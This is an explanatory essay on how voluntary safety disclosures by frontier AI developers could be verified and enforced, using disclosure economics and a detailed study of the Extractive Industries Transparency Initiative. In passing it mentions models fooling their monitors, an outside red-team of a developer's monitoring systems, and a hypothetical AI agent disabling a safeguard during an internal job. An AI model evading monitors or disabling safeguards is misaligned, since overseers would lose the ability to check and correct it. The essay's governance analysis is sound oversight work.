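# How voluntary safety reporting by frontier AI developers could be made verifiable and enforceable

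## What voluntary safety reporting is, and what would give it force

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish several kinds of document about the safety of their own work. A safety framework sets out a developer's rules for testing its models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and for acting on the results. A system card is released with a particular model and covers its tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they argue at length how dangerous a model is, and incident notices describing something that went wrong.

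Much of this reporting is voluntary, meaning that the company publishes information no law requires, under a pledge, a code or a membership. The law has begun to require some reporting. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how a model has been used. But neither text specifies what information about internal use developers should disclose or make public, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* So even when a report is compulsory, the company chooses much of what goes into it.

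### Why outsiders depend on the developers

Anyone with an account can probe a released model, but outsiders cannot watch a training run, inspect the systems that monitor a model, or see the tests that a company ran and then left out of its system card. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, describes developers' safety practices, testing procedures and governance as "often highly opaque".

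The gap is widest for models that a company uses internally to do AI research, generate training data or maintain its infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues say an outsider would want to know how long these models run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to get a model to fool its monitors. The answers are in the company's own logs. Anthropic staff used the company's Mythos Preview model widely during the later stages of its development, and the public knows this because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

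Developers sometimes let outsiders test their systems. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A competent outsider can evidently find problems that a developer's own staff have missed, but Rein could test these systems only because Anthropic agreed to it.

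### Disclosure, verification and sanction

Suppose a developer writes in a system card that an outside laboratory spent two weeks before release trying to get the model to help with a biological weapon. Publishing that sentence is disclosure. Verification means checking the claim against evidence that the developer does not control. The obvious evidence here is the laboratory's dated log, which is an independent record because someone other than the reporting party kept it. If the log shows three days of testing, all after release, verification has exposed a false statement, but the developer may still face no consequences. A sanction is a consequence that someone imposes for the false statement, such as a published finding of breach, the loss of a membership, a cancelled contract or a fine.

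People often use "transparency" to cover disclosure, verification and enforcement, although any one of them can exist without the others. A developer can disclose a great deal that nobody can check, and a heavy penalty for false reports deters little if no outsider could discover the falsehood. Sanctions may also come from outside the reporting scheme. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States through tort law, the law under which injured people sue for damages. If that is right, a company could face legal consequences for breaking a voluntary commitment, but an injured person would still need evidence that the company had broken it.

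### From a reported fact to changed conduct

Publishing a fact does not by itself make anyone safer. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) studied disclosure systems that American governments required, and described an "action cycle" behind those that worked. In this cycle, an organisation produces new information, and users notice it, understand it and act on it. The organisation then notices their response and changes its behaviour.

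Their clearest success is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County. From 1997, restaurants had to display a grade of A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue and those with a C lost it. Hygiene improved, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell significantly. Diners could understand the grade at a glance when choosing where to eat, and managers could see its effect on revenue.

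The case for state systems for disclosing medical errors was stronger, but they did much worse. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year, and some hospitals were ten times safer than others. But it often took a long investigation to tell an error from an unavoidable bad outcome, and few people are present when an error happens, so accurate reporting was very hard to enforce. Most patients ignored the report cards anyway and went where their doctor or insurer sent them or where an ambulance took them.

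The cycle has no separate step for checking the information. Fung and colleagues' main condition for success is that the information becomes part of both sides' routine decisions, which assumes that it is accurate. That assumption was reasonable in Los Angeles, where an inspector had scored every kitchen. Voluntary reporting by AI developers starts without an inspector, so it needs four steps: the developer reports a fact, someone can check it, someone who matters to the developer uses it, and the developer responds.

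The first link fails when the developer leaves the fact out or measures it in a flattering way. After the United States required manufacturers to disclose toxic releases, overall releases fell, but some firms changed only how they estimated their releases, and others may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were perhaps more toxic. An AI developer could likewise drop a test on which its new model does badly, or redefine what counts as a pass.

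Checking fails, as it did with medical errors, because the people who saw what happened work for the organisation that must report it. If an AI agent disables a safeguard during an internal research job, the evidence is what a few employees saw and a log file that belongs to the company.

Getting people to use safety reports is harder for AI than for restaurants. Few people choosing a chatbot will read a technical document first, and most could not judge it if they did. The plausible users of these reports are governments, large business customers, insurers, investors and the developer's own staff. A report matters to them if it informs a decision they already have to make, such as whether to sign a contract.

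A developer may respond to disclosure by improving what is measured without reducing the danger. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, cite evidence that when hospitals had to disclose some aspects of patient safety but not others, their actions could increase the unreported risks or discourage the admission of high-risk patients. Disclosure can also lead to real improvements early on, as when some chemical companies cut their pollution before the public or the press had reacted to the figures. Weil and colleagues add that disclosure systems deteriorate unless someone updates them. This is especially relevant to AI, where a test that distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones this year may no longer do so next year.

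Fung and colleagues say a scheme has effects if it changes how people behave, but is effective only if that change significantly advances the scheme's purpose. Performative reporting meets neither standard, because it formally fulfills a commitment without informing anyone or changing anyone's behavior.

The record of disclosure policies is not encouraging. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil examined eighteen transparency policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article, finds that environmental disclosure rules often fail to change behaviour, and that those working through legal mechanisms show more promise than those relying on persuasion or market pressure. Market pressure has worked for restaurant grades, but diners can easily choose another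 restaurant. People exposed to a severe AI accident seem closer to people living downstream of a factory, who have no such option, and many of them will not be the company's customers.

### When silence should count as bad news

An old argument in economics holds that voluntary disclosure needs much less help than this. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxes that each hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may be vague about the number but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

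If two sellers whose products differ in quality make the same vague statement, a buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay less than the better product is worth. The better seller therefore gains by stating its quality exactly and collecting the full price. The same argument applies to any two qualities, so every seller reveals its quality, which economists call unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal any piece of data but may not misreport it. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

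Under this argument, if an AI developer is known to test for four hazards but publishes results for only three, readers should assume that the fourth result was as bad as it could be. A developer that foresees this will publish all four unless the fourth really was that bad. If readers behaved this way, voluntary reporting would need little enforcement.

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed the evidence, mainly from healthcare, education and finance, and concluded that unravelling often fails to occur in practice. Milgrom had stated that unravelling requires communication to cost nothing and the audience to be able to detect that something is missing. Grossman also needed buyers to be able to verify cheaply what the seller says. All three conditions are doubtful for frontier AI.

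Readers may not notice when a developer leaves information out of a report, or may judge the omission too generously. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory experiment in which one player held private information and could reveal it to another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, so it made sense for them to withhold bad news. Readers of system cards get little such feedback, and may not know about a test that a card leaves out. A fixed list of questions helps because readers can see which ones a developer hasn't answered.

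Some claims cannot be checked at all. Grossman's example is a doctor who announces, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". Nobody can verify that, mostly because "best" is not defined. "Our safeguards are robust" has the same defect, and the argument from silence gives no reason to believe it. For such cases, Grossman suggested that the seller could promise to pay if something observable goes wrong, such as a car breaking down. Under a full warranty, the payment equals the buyer's whole loss, so the buyer no longer needs to know the quality. This could work for small, countable AI failures, but a catastrophe might cost more than any company could pay, and the promise would then cover only part of the loss.

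The third difficulty is that a reporter may have an innocent reason for silence, such as having nothing to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* models a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive, which lets a seller with a bad result keep quiet and pass for one with no result. A reporter may also stay silent because disclosure would harm it. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, restates two results by Robert Verrecchia. A firm discloses only when its news is good enough, and that threshold rises with the cost of disclosing and falls as the information becomes more precise. Disclosure can harm AI developers too, since details of a safeguard can help an attacker get around it.

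Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models how a technology race can discourage safety reporting. In the model, a laboratory finds proof that its AI has a dangerous capability. A public warning would let defenders prepare, but it would also hint to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival might speed up. The laboratory warns only if the burden of reporting is below b − Kx, where b is its benefit from warning, K is what it loses if the rival speeds up, and x is the probability that the rival does so. K is larger for a laboratory with a valuable lead. As an illustration, suppose the burden is spread evenly between 0 and 10, b is 4, and the rival is certain to speed up. The laboratory then reports 30% of its dangerous findings if K is 1, and 10% if K is 3.

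In this model, a laboratory that stays silent may be withholding a real hazard, or there may have been nothing to find. Even a laboratory that does careful safety work may withhold a hazard simply because reporting takes money and effort, such as paying for independent validation or removing details that would help an attacker. With the numbers above, a laboratory would withhold 60% of its dangerous findings even if no rival ever sped up. The prospect of a rival speeding up raises that share to 70% or 90%, depending on how much the laboratory has to lose. These results are theoretical, and Ding notes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Mythos Preview altered OpenAI's release schedule. They still matter for designing a scheme, because rewarding public warnings can produce more of them and also make each one more likely to prompt a rival to speed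 up. Adding a confidential channel beside the public one sharply reduces that second effect. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar remedy for practical reasons, with summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators and trusted third parties. Good reasons for keeping information from competitors seldom justify keeping it from a checker bound to secrecy.

### An early design for AI

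Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) had proposed much of this in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind. Under their plan, developers would report their training runs and planned uses only to governments. They would share information on risks, safeguards and incidents, including near misses, with governments, other developers and independent experts. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, so a company that stayed out would miss what its competitors had learned.

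The proposal adds two more measures for a voluntary version. Reports that might embarrass a company could circulate without its name, although governments would normally see the name. Developers could also pay a deposit on joining and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith. Kolt and colleagues identify deliberate misreporting as a danger, but they propose legal penalties and regulator-approved auditors only for the compulsory version. The proposal plans disclosure carefully, and the deposit is the beginning of a sanction, but the voluntary version has almost no verification. Nobody has the job of catching false reports, and the proposal does not settle who would judge good faith before the deposit is returned.

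### Six questions for any scheme

Older schemes in mining, pollution control and telecommunications had to settle the points this proposal left open. Six questions can be used to compare these schemes with one another and with what AI developers do now.

1. Who decides what members report? A company that picks its own topics can leave out the worst one without anyone noticing. Some schemes give the choice to a multi-stakeholder group, a body of government, company and civil society representatives.

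2. What independent record exists? The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), a voluntary standard for disclosure on oil, gas and mining, can compare what companies say they paid with what governments say they received. AI has few such natural pairs. Outside testers' logs and cloud providers' records of computing use are candidates.

3. Who checks? The checker needs the skill to understand the evidence and enough access to find what the developer did not volunteer.

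4. Who pays the checker? Sellers have paid for certification since at least 1894, when American fire insurers set up a bureau that tested electrical devices for a fee. The arrangement can work, but Dranove and Jin point to stock analysts employed by the brokerages that were selling the shares, and to the bond-rating agencies that drew much of the blame for the 2008 financial crisis.

5. Who rules on a failure? Someone has to decide that a report was false or a promise broken, and then order a repair or impose a penalty. If the members make that decision themselves, each has a reason to be lenient with the others.

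6. What does leaving cost? This is the exit cost. A member that can walk away and lose nothing will accept a sanction only when the sanction is milder than the embarrassment of quitting. Under the 2024 proposal a departing developer would have lost its competitors' safety reports and whatever remained of its deposit.

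## How the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative checks its members

The EITI has had to answer all six questions in writing, and it has changed some of its answers several times. It started with a fairly narrow problem. Oil and mining companies pay governments large sums in taxes, royalties and fees, and in the early 2000s many companies and governments did not disclose the amounts. Citizens could not tell how much their country had earned or whether officials had taken a share. The EITI adopted its founding principles in 2003 to get both sides to publish their figures.

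EITI's members are countries, and each member government must ensure that the companies operating on its territory also report. Fifty-five countries belonged at the end of 2025, according to EITI's *2025 Progress Report*. *Burkina Faso withdraws from EITI, creates its own oversight body* (Cassels, 2026) reported in December 2026 that Burkina Faso is leaving.

A multi-stakeholder group oversees the work in each country, and an international Board sits above these national groups. Under the rules EITI (2025) published in May, the Board has 20 representatives of member countries, supporting countries, companies and civil society, plus their alternates and a chair. It decides by consensus, so any constituency can make it difficult to reach a harsh decision.

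Officials from the countries that the EITI assesses help run the body that grades them. allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) reported that the head of Liberia's national secretariat was elected as an alternate Board member in October 2026, less than three months after the EITI announced the country's latest score.

### Comparing two sets of books

Suppose a mining company reports that it paid $100 million in royalties last year, and the treasury reports receiving $92 million. The national group hires an Independent Administrator, usually an accounting firm, to compare the figures, a step called reconciliation. The administrator finds that $5 million left the company in December and reached the treasury in January. Another $1 million was a licence fee the company had listed as a royalty. Nobody can account for the last $2 million, so it goes into the country's published report as an unexplained difference.

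The comparison is useful because two organisations with different interests recorded the same payment. If an official pockets part of a royalty, the two records will differ unless the company agrees to understate what it paid. The work is also fairly routine. For its 2024 payments report, UK EITI (2025) planned to write to companies on 28 March and have their returns by 25 April.

Matching company and government figures show only that the government received what the company paid. Suppose a company's contract sets the royalty at 10% of sales, and the company sells $1.3 billion of ore but declares only $1 billion. It pays $100 million and the treasury records $100 million, so the records match even though the company owed $130 million. Finding the missing $30 million would require checking the contract, the tonnage and the selling price, none of which are in the payment records.

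The EITI Standard, the rulebook that members agree to follow, now covers contracts, licences, production, exports and each company's ultimate owners, as well as payments. Some of these figures can be checked against records that foreign governments keep for their own reasons. Cameroon reported exporting 22 kilograms of gold in 2023, while the United Arab Emirates alone recorded importing more than 15 tonnes from Cameroon that year, roughly 680 times as much. Reconciliation could not have caught this, because smuggled gold produces no royalty for companies or the government to record. Trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, such as confusion over where a shipment began, but these are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

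A government that controls the budget for the comparison can delay it without disputing any figures. In Nigeria the government funds the Independent Administrator, and in 2026 the national group told the EITI that a budget shortfall had delayed hiring one. Nigeria's report on 2024 would therefore be late, according to Addeh (2026), in *Nigeria Risks EITI Sanction as Board Declines 12-month Validation Extension Request*.

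### From evidence to a decision

Reconciliation tests particular figures. In 2006 the EITI introduced validation, which tests whether a country meets the Standard as a whole, including whether campaigners can take part without fear.

The country bears the burden of proof. Before the start date, the national group fills in Board-approved templates and cites a public document for each claim where one exists. A consultant or the Independent Administrator may help. In Britain, government, industry and civil society each had to complete a template about their own part in the process, and the group planned to review the drafts at a workshop in February 2025 (UK EITI, 2025).

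The EITI's International Secretariat, its permanent staff in Oslo, also publicly invites views on how well the three constituencies are taking part, so a campaign group can write to the assessors without going through its own government. A Validation team within the Secretariat reads the templates and the responses. It may then interview people by video, consult outside experts or, in exceptional cases, visit the country.

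The team drafts a mark for each requirement and proposes corrective actions, which are specific changes the country must make by a set date. ThisDay's *EITI Hands Nigeria 15 Corrective Actions for Execution Before 2026 Validation Exercise* (2024) reported that Nigeria received fifteen after its previous Validation. One was for the government, working with the national group, to document what it was doing to remove obstacles to civil society's participation.

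The national group then has four weeks to comment and add evidence. The Secretariat gives priority to comments that the whole group has agreed, though it should allow for people who cannot get their views into the group's submission. If something happens after Validation has begun, such as the arrest of a campaigner, the Secretariat counts it only if the group, on which the government sits, endorses the submission. A campaigner who writes alone can still reach the Board's Validation Committee, and the Board may consider recent evidence that stakeholder engagement has become considerably worse.

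The Validation Committee reviews the file and makes a recommendation, and the full Board decides the scores and their consequences. The documents stay confidential until the Board decides, and are then made public. Britain's Validation began in July 2025, and the Board gave Britain 87.5 points on 19 November (EITI, *United Kingdom 2025 Validation Report*, 2025).

### Who does the assessing

Outsiders used to have a larger part in Validation. Oxfam America's 2010 statement *Oil and mining transparency initiative grants extensions to broad range of countries* described early Validation as an assessment by an external third party. From 2016 the Secretariat prepared the assessment itself, and an outside firm, the Independent Validator, reviewed it in a country's first Validation. At that time, the Secretariat's assessment team usually included people who were also helping the country to comply,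 according to EITI (2021).

In April 2021 the EITI dropped the Independent Validator and assigned support and assessment to separate teams within its Secretariat. A country team now helps the government prepare, and a Validation team assesses the country. The Validation Committee may bring in an outside expert but does not have to. The same Secretariat therefore still supports the countries it assesses.

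EITI's *Draft outline for a revised Validation model* (2020) acknowledged concerns about the "dual role" of people who coach a country and then judge it. The working group behind the paper also worried about whether Validation would stay credible without an outside validator. Cost was one of the reasons for the review, and the group wanted a system the EITI could afford.

Dropping the Independent Validator probably saved more money than time. Britain's first Validation took more than sixteen months, from July 2018 to November 2019, but according to the dates in UK EITI's *What is EITI?*, the Independent Validator finished its report only two weeks after the Secretariat's initial assessment came out.

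The separation between the Secretariat's Validation team and its country teams is also looser in practice than on paper. Gilbert Makore briefed the Board in 2024 on progress in English-speaking Africa. He was also part of the mission that visited Nigeria for its Validation in August 2026, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The rules let the Validation team consult the country team, so his presence did not necessarily break them, and he may have had no say in the marks. But a Nigerian campaigner with a complaint about the EITI's support work would have met one of the people responsible for it.

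The Secretariat also recruits new members, which gives it another reason to want countries to score well. It has still recommended low scores. In 2025, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Tajikistan each received between 55 and 56 points. But outsiders have no second assessment to compare with the Secretariat's, so they cannot easily tell whether even these scores were too high.

### How the points add up

Since July 2025 the Board has given each requirement one of six marks. The same labels apply to the averages.

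| Label | Points for one requirement | Range for an average | What a requirement needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 100 | 91 or more | Everything, including optional parts, with routine disclosure by governments and companies |
| Very good | 90 | 80–90 | All compulsory parts, with the objective fulfilled |
| Good | 70 | 65–79 | Minor technical gaps, with the objective mostly fulfilled |
| Limited | 50 | 50–64 | Limited implementation, with the objective partly fulfilled |
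| Poor | 25 | 25–49 | Significant parts missing and the objective unfulfilled |
| Very poor | 0 | 0–24 | Nothing in place |

A country that improves on a requirement without reaching the next mark can earn ten extra points, raising a "good" from 70 to 80. The guide to Validation (EITI, 2025) also allows the Board to overlook minor gaps and award a "very good" if the country has achieved the requirement's underlying purpose. The 2020 paper acknowledged that judging by purpose makes assessments more subjective and could lead to inconsistent treatment, but argued that a purely technical test rewards box-ticking.

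The requirements fall into three components: stakeholder engagement, transparency, and outcomes and impact. The Secretariat averages the marks within each component and then averages the three results. A country can then gain up to three extra points for using the EITI effectively, for example against corruption. A country with component scores of 82, 72 and 92 averages 82, and all three extra points would raise its score to 85.

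The components count equally, but engagement has four requirements and transparency has as many as 27, so each engagement requirement carries far more weight. Raising the mark for civil society engagement from 50 to 70 adds about 1.7 points to the overall score, while the same improvement on one of 27 transparency requirements adds about 0.25.

Extra points can also change a country's rating and the consequences that follow. allAfrica's *Liberia Earns 'Very Good' Eiti Rating* (2026) reported that Liberia scored 80 in July 2026, including one extra point. If the EITI added the point in the usual way, Liberia's average before the extra point was 79, which is rated "good", and the point delayed its next Validation by about a year. Three extra points could lift a country from 47 to 50, out of the range that leads to suspension.

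The EITI Board must suspend a country that is marked "poor" or "very poor" for government, company or civil society engagement, whatever its overall score. A country therefore can't use excellent disclosure to make up for harassing the people who would use the information. For example, a country could score 90 for government engagement, 90 for company engagement, 25 for civil society engagement and 70 for the running of its national group, which gives it an average of 68.75 for the engagement component. With 78 for transparency and 80 for outcomes, its overall score would be about 76, comfortably "good", but the Board would still have to suspend it because of its civil society mark.

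### Deadlines, suspension and appeals

The clearest rule concerns late data, because anyone can see whether a report has come out. A country must publish its figures for a financial year within two years of that year's end, so data for 2023 was due by 31 December 2025. The Board suspends a country that misses the deadline. If the suspension lasts more than a year, the Board delists the country, ending its membership.

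Under this rule, five of the 56 members were suspended as of June 2024 for missing reporting deadlines, according to Board minutes from EITI (2024). Member countries on the Board responded by suggesting that the Secretariat reduce the reporting burden.

Under the Standard, a country with an overall score below 50 is also temporarily suspended, although the EITI's explanatory leaflet says only that it "may be" suspended. The Board has explicit discretion over whether to suspend a country that has improved on none of the three components since its last Validation, or has slipped badly on one. It first considers factors such as the size of the country's extractive sector, political upheaval and whether the national group tried in good faith. A country that repeatedly fails to progress is delisted.

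The Board can order a targeted assessment of a suspected breach before the next Validation is due, and it must suspend or delist a country that is plainly violating a significant part of the Standard. If a suspended country does not fix the problem by a date the Board sets, the Board delists it. A delisted country can reapply at any time.

Mid-term monitoring, introduced in 2025, adds a lighter check halfway between Validations. It covers every requirement marked "poor" or "very poor". For a country whose overall score is "limited" or worse, it also covers requirements marked "limited". A country with a "good" overall score but a "limited" mark for data quality therefore gets no mid-term check on its data quality, and may wait four years for its next Validation.

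To get more time, a country's national group must apply before the deadline and show that it was making steady progress until exceptional circumstances intervened. In 2026, Nigeria asked to postpone its Validation by a year because of a budget shortfall. The Board refused, saying that the government controlled its own budget and that the 2023 report was recent enough to assess. It added that elections expected in early 2027 would probably lead to the national group being disbanded, which would make a delayed assessment harder. In 2010, by contrast, the Board refused only Equatorial Guinea an extension of the first Validation deadline, and Oxfam America asked it to explain why it had been so generous to the other countries.

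A country that objects to its scores or its suspension can ask the Board to reconsider. If it disagrees with the Board's answer, it can appeal only to the next ordinary meeting of the EITI's members, not to an outside tribunal.

### What changed in 2025

The EITI had already relaxed its rules once. Under the 2016 system, a country that had not fully met every requirement by its third Validation faced suspension. The Board stopped applying this rule to countries making credible efforts, and the rule was left out of the 2021 model. As written, it would have required the Board to suspend Iraq, Kazakhstan and Tajikistan, which scored in the mid-fifties on their third Validations in 2025.

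The 2025 revision changed the scoring, the timetable and the safeguard on engagement.

| | 2021 model | 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Points for one requirement | 0, 30, 60, 90 or 100 | 0, 25, 50, 70, 90 or 100 |
| Label for an overall score of 80 | Moderate | Very good |
| Extra points | Up to 5, added to one component | Up to 3, added to the overall score |
| Middling mark for engagement | Suspension | Corrective actions, then suspension if there is no progress |
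| Next Validation, most countries | 1–3 years | 2–5 years |
| Next Validation, lowest scorers | 1–2 years | 2–3 years |
| Check in between | None | Mid-term monitoring |

The old labels needed fixing because they were inconsistent. EITI's *Broader issues for discussion* (2024), a set of slides for member countries, pointed out that 60 points meant "mostly met" for a single requirement but "fairly low" for an average. A country that had mostly met every requirement would therefore be rated "fairly low" overall. The new labels are consistent but also more favorable. The nearest equivalent of "mostly met" now earns 70 points, and a country with that result on every requirement would be rated "good". Liberia went from "moderate" to "very good" between its last two Validations, and the new labels alone could account for much of the change.

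The safeguard on engagement changed more. Under the 2021 model, the Board had to suspend a country at once if it had only "partly met" the requirement on civil society. The closest mark today is "limited". The Board responds to that mark by setting corrective actions with a deadline, and it suspends the country only if the deadline passes without progress.

The EITI justified the revision partly by workload. Countries had asked for longer intervals between assessments, and the EITI argued that fewer assessments would leave them more time for reforms. Their complaints had some basis. Gabon's national coordinator told the Board in 2024 that many countries lacked the staff and money to keep up with new demands. The EITI also argued that setting deadlines for corrective actions would get problems fixed sooner than waiting for the next Validation. That is true, but the old rule had imposed the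 penalty immediately.

A better argument for the new safeguard is that a Board working by consensus may be reluctant to suspend a country for a moderate failing, especially when some Board members' own countries could be next. The Board should find it easier to agree on a list of corrective actions with deadlines, and it can still suspend a country that ignores the list. The safeguard works only if the Board is willing to do so.

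Civil society groups have reason to doubt that it will. During a dispute over the Philippines in 2022, the Board's civil society members defended automatic suspension as a deliberate choice that every constituency had accepted. They argued in Publish What You Pay's *Statement by the Civil Society Constituency of the EITI Board* that transparency does not lead to accountability unless people are free to discuss and use what governments publish. Under the new rule, a government that restricts its critics enough to receive a "limited" mark keeps its good standing until the deadline, and can then avoid suspension by showing progress, even if the problem remains.

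The EITI's documents also differ on how long that may take. The Standard refers to a period that the Board sets, while the EITI's leaflet comparing the two models describes suspension for lack of progress "before the next assessment". For a country with a high overall score, the next full Validation could be five years away.

Civil society's representatives on the Board returned to the subject in 2026, in the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *EITI Should Do Better to Protect Civic Space*. They wrote that the EITI already had adequate tools but often used them badly, sometimes for lack of political will. They added that many campaigners thought the Secretariat at times put political convenience first. They wanted certain warning signs to trigger a response automatically or nearly so; the 2025 revision had removed something similar for middling marks. They also wanted every national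 group to be required to monitor whether civil society can work freely, which the Standard only "expects" of them. The EITI plans to finish its next revision of the Standard by 2028.

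## What happened when members were suspended, removed or left

The EITI's Board has found deadlines easier to enforce than other rules. Guyana missed the deadline to publish its report on 2020, and the Board suspended the country on 1 February 2023. President Irfaan Ali called the delay unacceptable and promised to expose whoever was responsible. He said that floods had hindered data collection and that Guyana's own multi-stakeholder group had delayed the terms of reference for the consultant. Kaieteur News (2023), a Guyanese newspaper, reported that Guyana published the report on 30 June and that the Board lifted the suspension.

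Guyana's government could end the embarrassment of suspension by publishing one report, and nobody could dispute whether it had been published. The suspension also seems to have sped up the work. The Board had agreed to lift it if the report appeared within six months of its deadline, and Guyana published its report on 2020 on the last day of that period.

The suspension did not improve the rest of Guyana's EITI work. The country installed a new multi-stakeholder group in August 2025, and major civil society organisations immediately challenged the selection process. After a mediator intervened, a second selection in November produced five civil society members, but Policy Forum Guyana and the Guyana Human Rights Association boycotted that selection. At the end of the year, civil society still did not have its full membership, according to Kaieteur News (2026). The EITI sent a delegation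 in January 2026, but the Board's civil society representatives noted in the Natural Resource Governance Institute's article that they could not join it.

When the Board refused to postpone Nigeria's 2026 Validation, it said the national group could ask the Validation Committee to consider the late figures from the 2024 report when the group commented on the draft assessment. Addeh also reported that the Board considered Nigeria well prepared for an assessment, with a national group that met regularly and a secretariat of more than 100 people. Nigeria was still taking part after the refusal, and assessors visited in August.

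The EITI completed a targeted assessment of Honduras in late 2023 and a second in March 2025. The second found that the country's EITI work had stalled, with little government engagement and no effective multi-stakeholder oversight. The Board then delisted Honduras and encouraged reforms that would let it reapply, according to the EITI. The Board also suspended Myanmar after the military coup of February 2021 and later delisted it because, the EITI explained, conflict had made shared governance and data disclosure unfeasible. Neither removal fixed the underlying problems, but both stopped a government from claiming to be a member while it was not meeting its commitments.

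### Azerbaijan's exit in 2017

Azerbaijan was the first country to join the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), in 2003, the first to publish an EITI report, in 2005, and the first to pass the EITI's compliance test, in 2009. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, reported that in the years before Azerbaijan's suspension, the government jailed activists and journalists and restricted how independent groups could operate and raise money. The EITI downgraded the country from full member to candidate in April 2015. In October 2016 it gave the government four months to remove the legal and bureaucratic obstacles facing civil society.

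The government changed some regulations in January 2017 and said it had now completed every corrective action. Human Rights Watch called the changes superficial. The Board welcomed them but ruled, in EITI's *Decision on the suspension of Azerbaijan*, that the government had not fully carried out the corrective actions, and suspended the country in March. According to EITI, the Board commended Azerbaijan's plans to publish data through government systems at the same meeting, so the suspension was not over the quality of the figures.

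Azerbaijan withdrew within days. In its *Statement on future of EITI in Azerbaijan*, the government called the suspension unfair and complained that the EITI's mandate had moved far from transparency in oil, gas and mining. The complaint about the mandate had some basis, since the EITI's current civil society rules date from 2015, twelve years after Azerbaijan signed up. But the government had accepted the EITI's earlier favourable judgements, and it listed them proudly in the same statement.

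Leaving looked expensive at the time. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the European Investment Bank were considering loans of up to €4.5 billion for two pipelines to carry Azerbaijani gas to Turkey and Europe. bne IntelliNews, a business news service, said that such lenders used the EITI as an informal guide and that the suspension endangered the project's timetable. Human Rights Watch urged development banks to stop funding Azerbaijan's extractive industry.

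These were a forecast and an appeal, not evidence that any bank refused to lend to Azerbaijan. The government knew about the loans when it left the EITI. It must have expected the banks to lend anyway, or decided that keeping control over its critics was worth the risk of losing the loans. The EITI could not withhold the loans itself. Only the banks could, and although they had endorsed the initiative, they had no obligation to punish a country for quitting it.

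### The Philippines and the consensus rule

The Board reached the opposite decision about the Philippines five years later, and the government still left.

The main issue in the case was "red-tagging", the practice of labelling people or organisations as supporters of communist terrorists. Bantay Kita, a coalition of Philippine civil society groups, reported cases to the EITI in a "shadow report". Validation found that campaigners were active in the EITI and often criticised the government, but that activists in mining regions feared reprisals. Some groups had stopped holding events about mining in certain areas.

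In February 2022 the Board gave the Philippines 80 points overall but marked civil society engagement "partly met", which under the rules then in force required suspension. According to EITI's *The Philippines has achieved a moderate overall score* (2022), the Board found breaches of its civil society rules but "did not reach consensus on the consequences". Instead, it set corrective actions and scheduled a review for October, with suspension to follow if there was a lack of progress. It added that the decision could not count as a precedent.

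The Board works by consensus, so its government and company members had evidently accepted that breaches occurred. They disagreed with the civil society members about the penalty. In a statement published by Publish What You Pay, the civil society members said the other constituencies had blocked their attempts to have the country suspended and had made an exception for it.

The rule said that the Board must suspend, but a suspension still needed a Board decision. Under a consensus rule, disagreement leaves the default in place, which here meant no penalty for the Philippines. The EITI could instead have made a "partly met" mark trigger suspension unless the Board agreed to waive it. The same disagreement would then have left the country suspended.

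On 20 June 2022, ten days before President Rodrigo Duterte's term ended, Finance Secretary Carlos Dominguez withdrew the Philippines from the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI). Rappler, a Philippine news site, reported both sides' accounts.

Dominguez called Validation "unduly subjective, biased and unfair". He objected to what he described as irrelevant measures, unverified allegations from foreigners and people without an electoral mandate, and demands that violated Philippine sovereignty. Parts of the record give his complaint some support. The Board wrote of "alleged" intimidation and of killings "possibly" linked to the victims' positions on mining. Cielo Magno, a board member of Bantay Kita, also sat on the EITI Board that ruled on the case. But she could not have imposed a decision on the Board's other constituencies, and Dominguez's department chaired the Philippine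 EITI, so the government had ample opportunity to answer the allegations.

Magno said the withdrawal came as a shock, because campaigners wanted fairly simple remedies, such as a government denial that red-tagged members were communists. She accepted that the finance department could keep publishing data without the EITI, but no outside standard would then govern how much it disclosed, and the government would have less reason to deal with its critics. She and Jaybee Garganera, of the anti-mining alliance Alyansa Tigil Mina, suspected that Dominguez wanted to get out before the October review could embarrass the government. The timing is consistent with both their suspicion and his stated reasons, and he had not replied to Rappler's questions about it.

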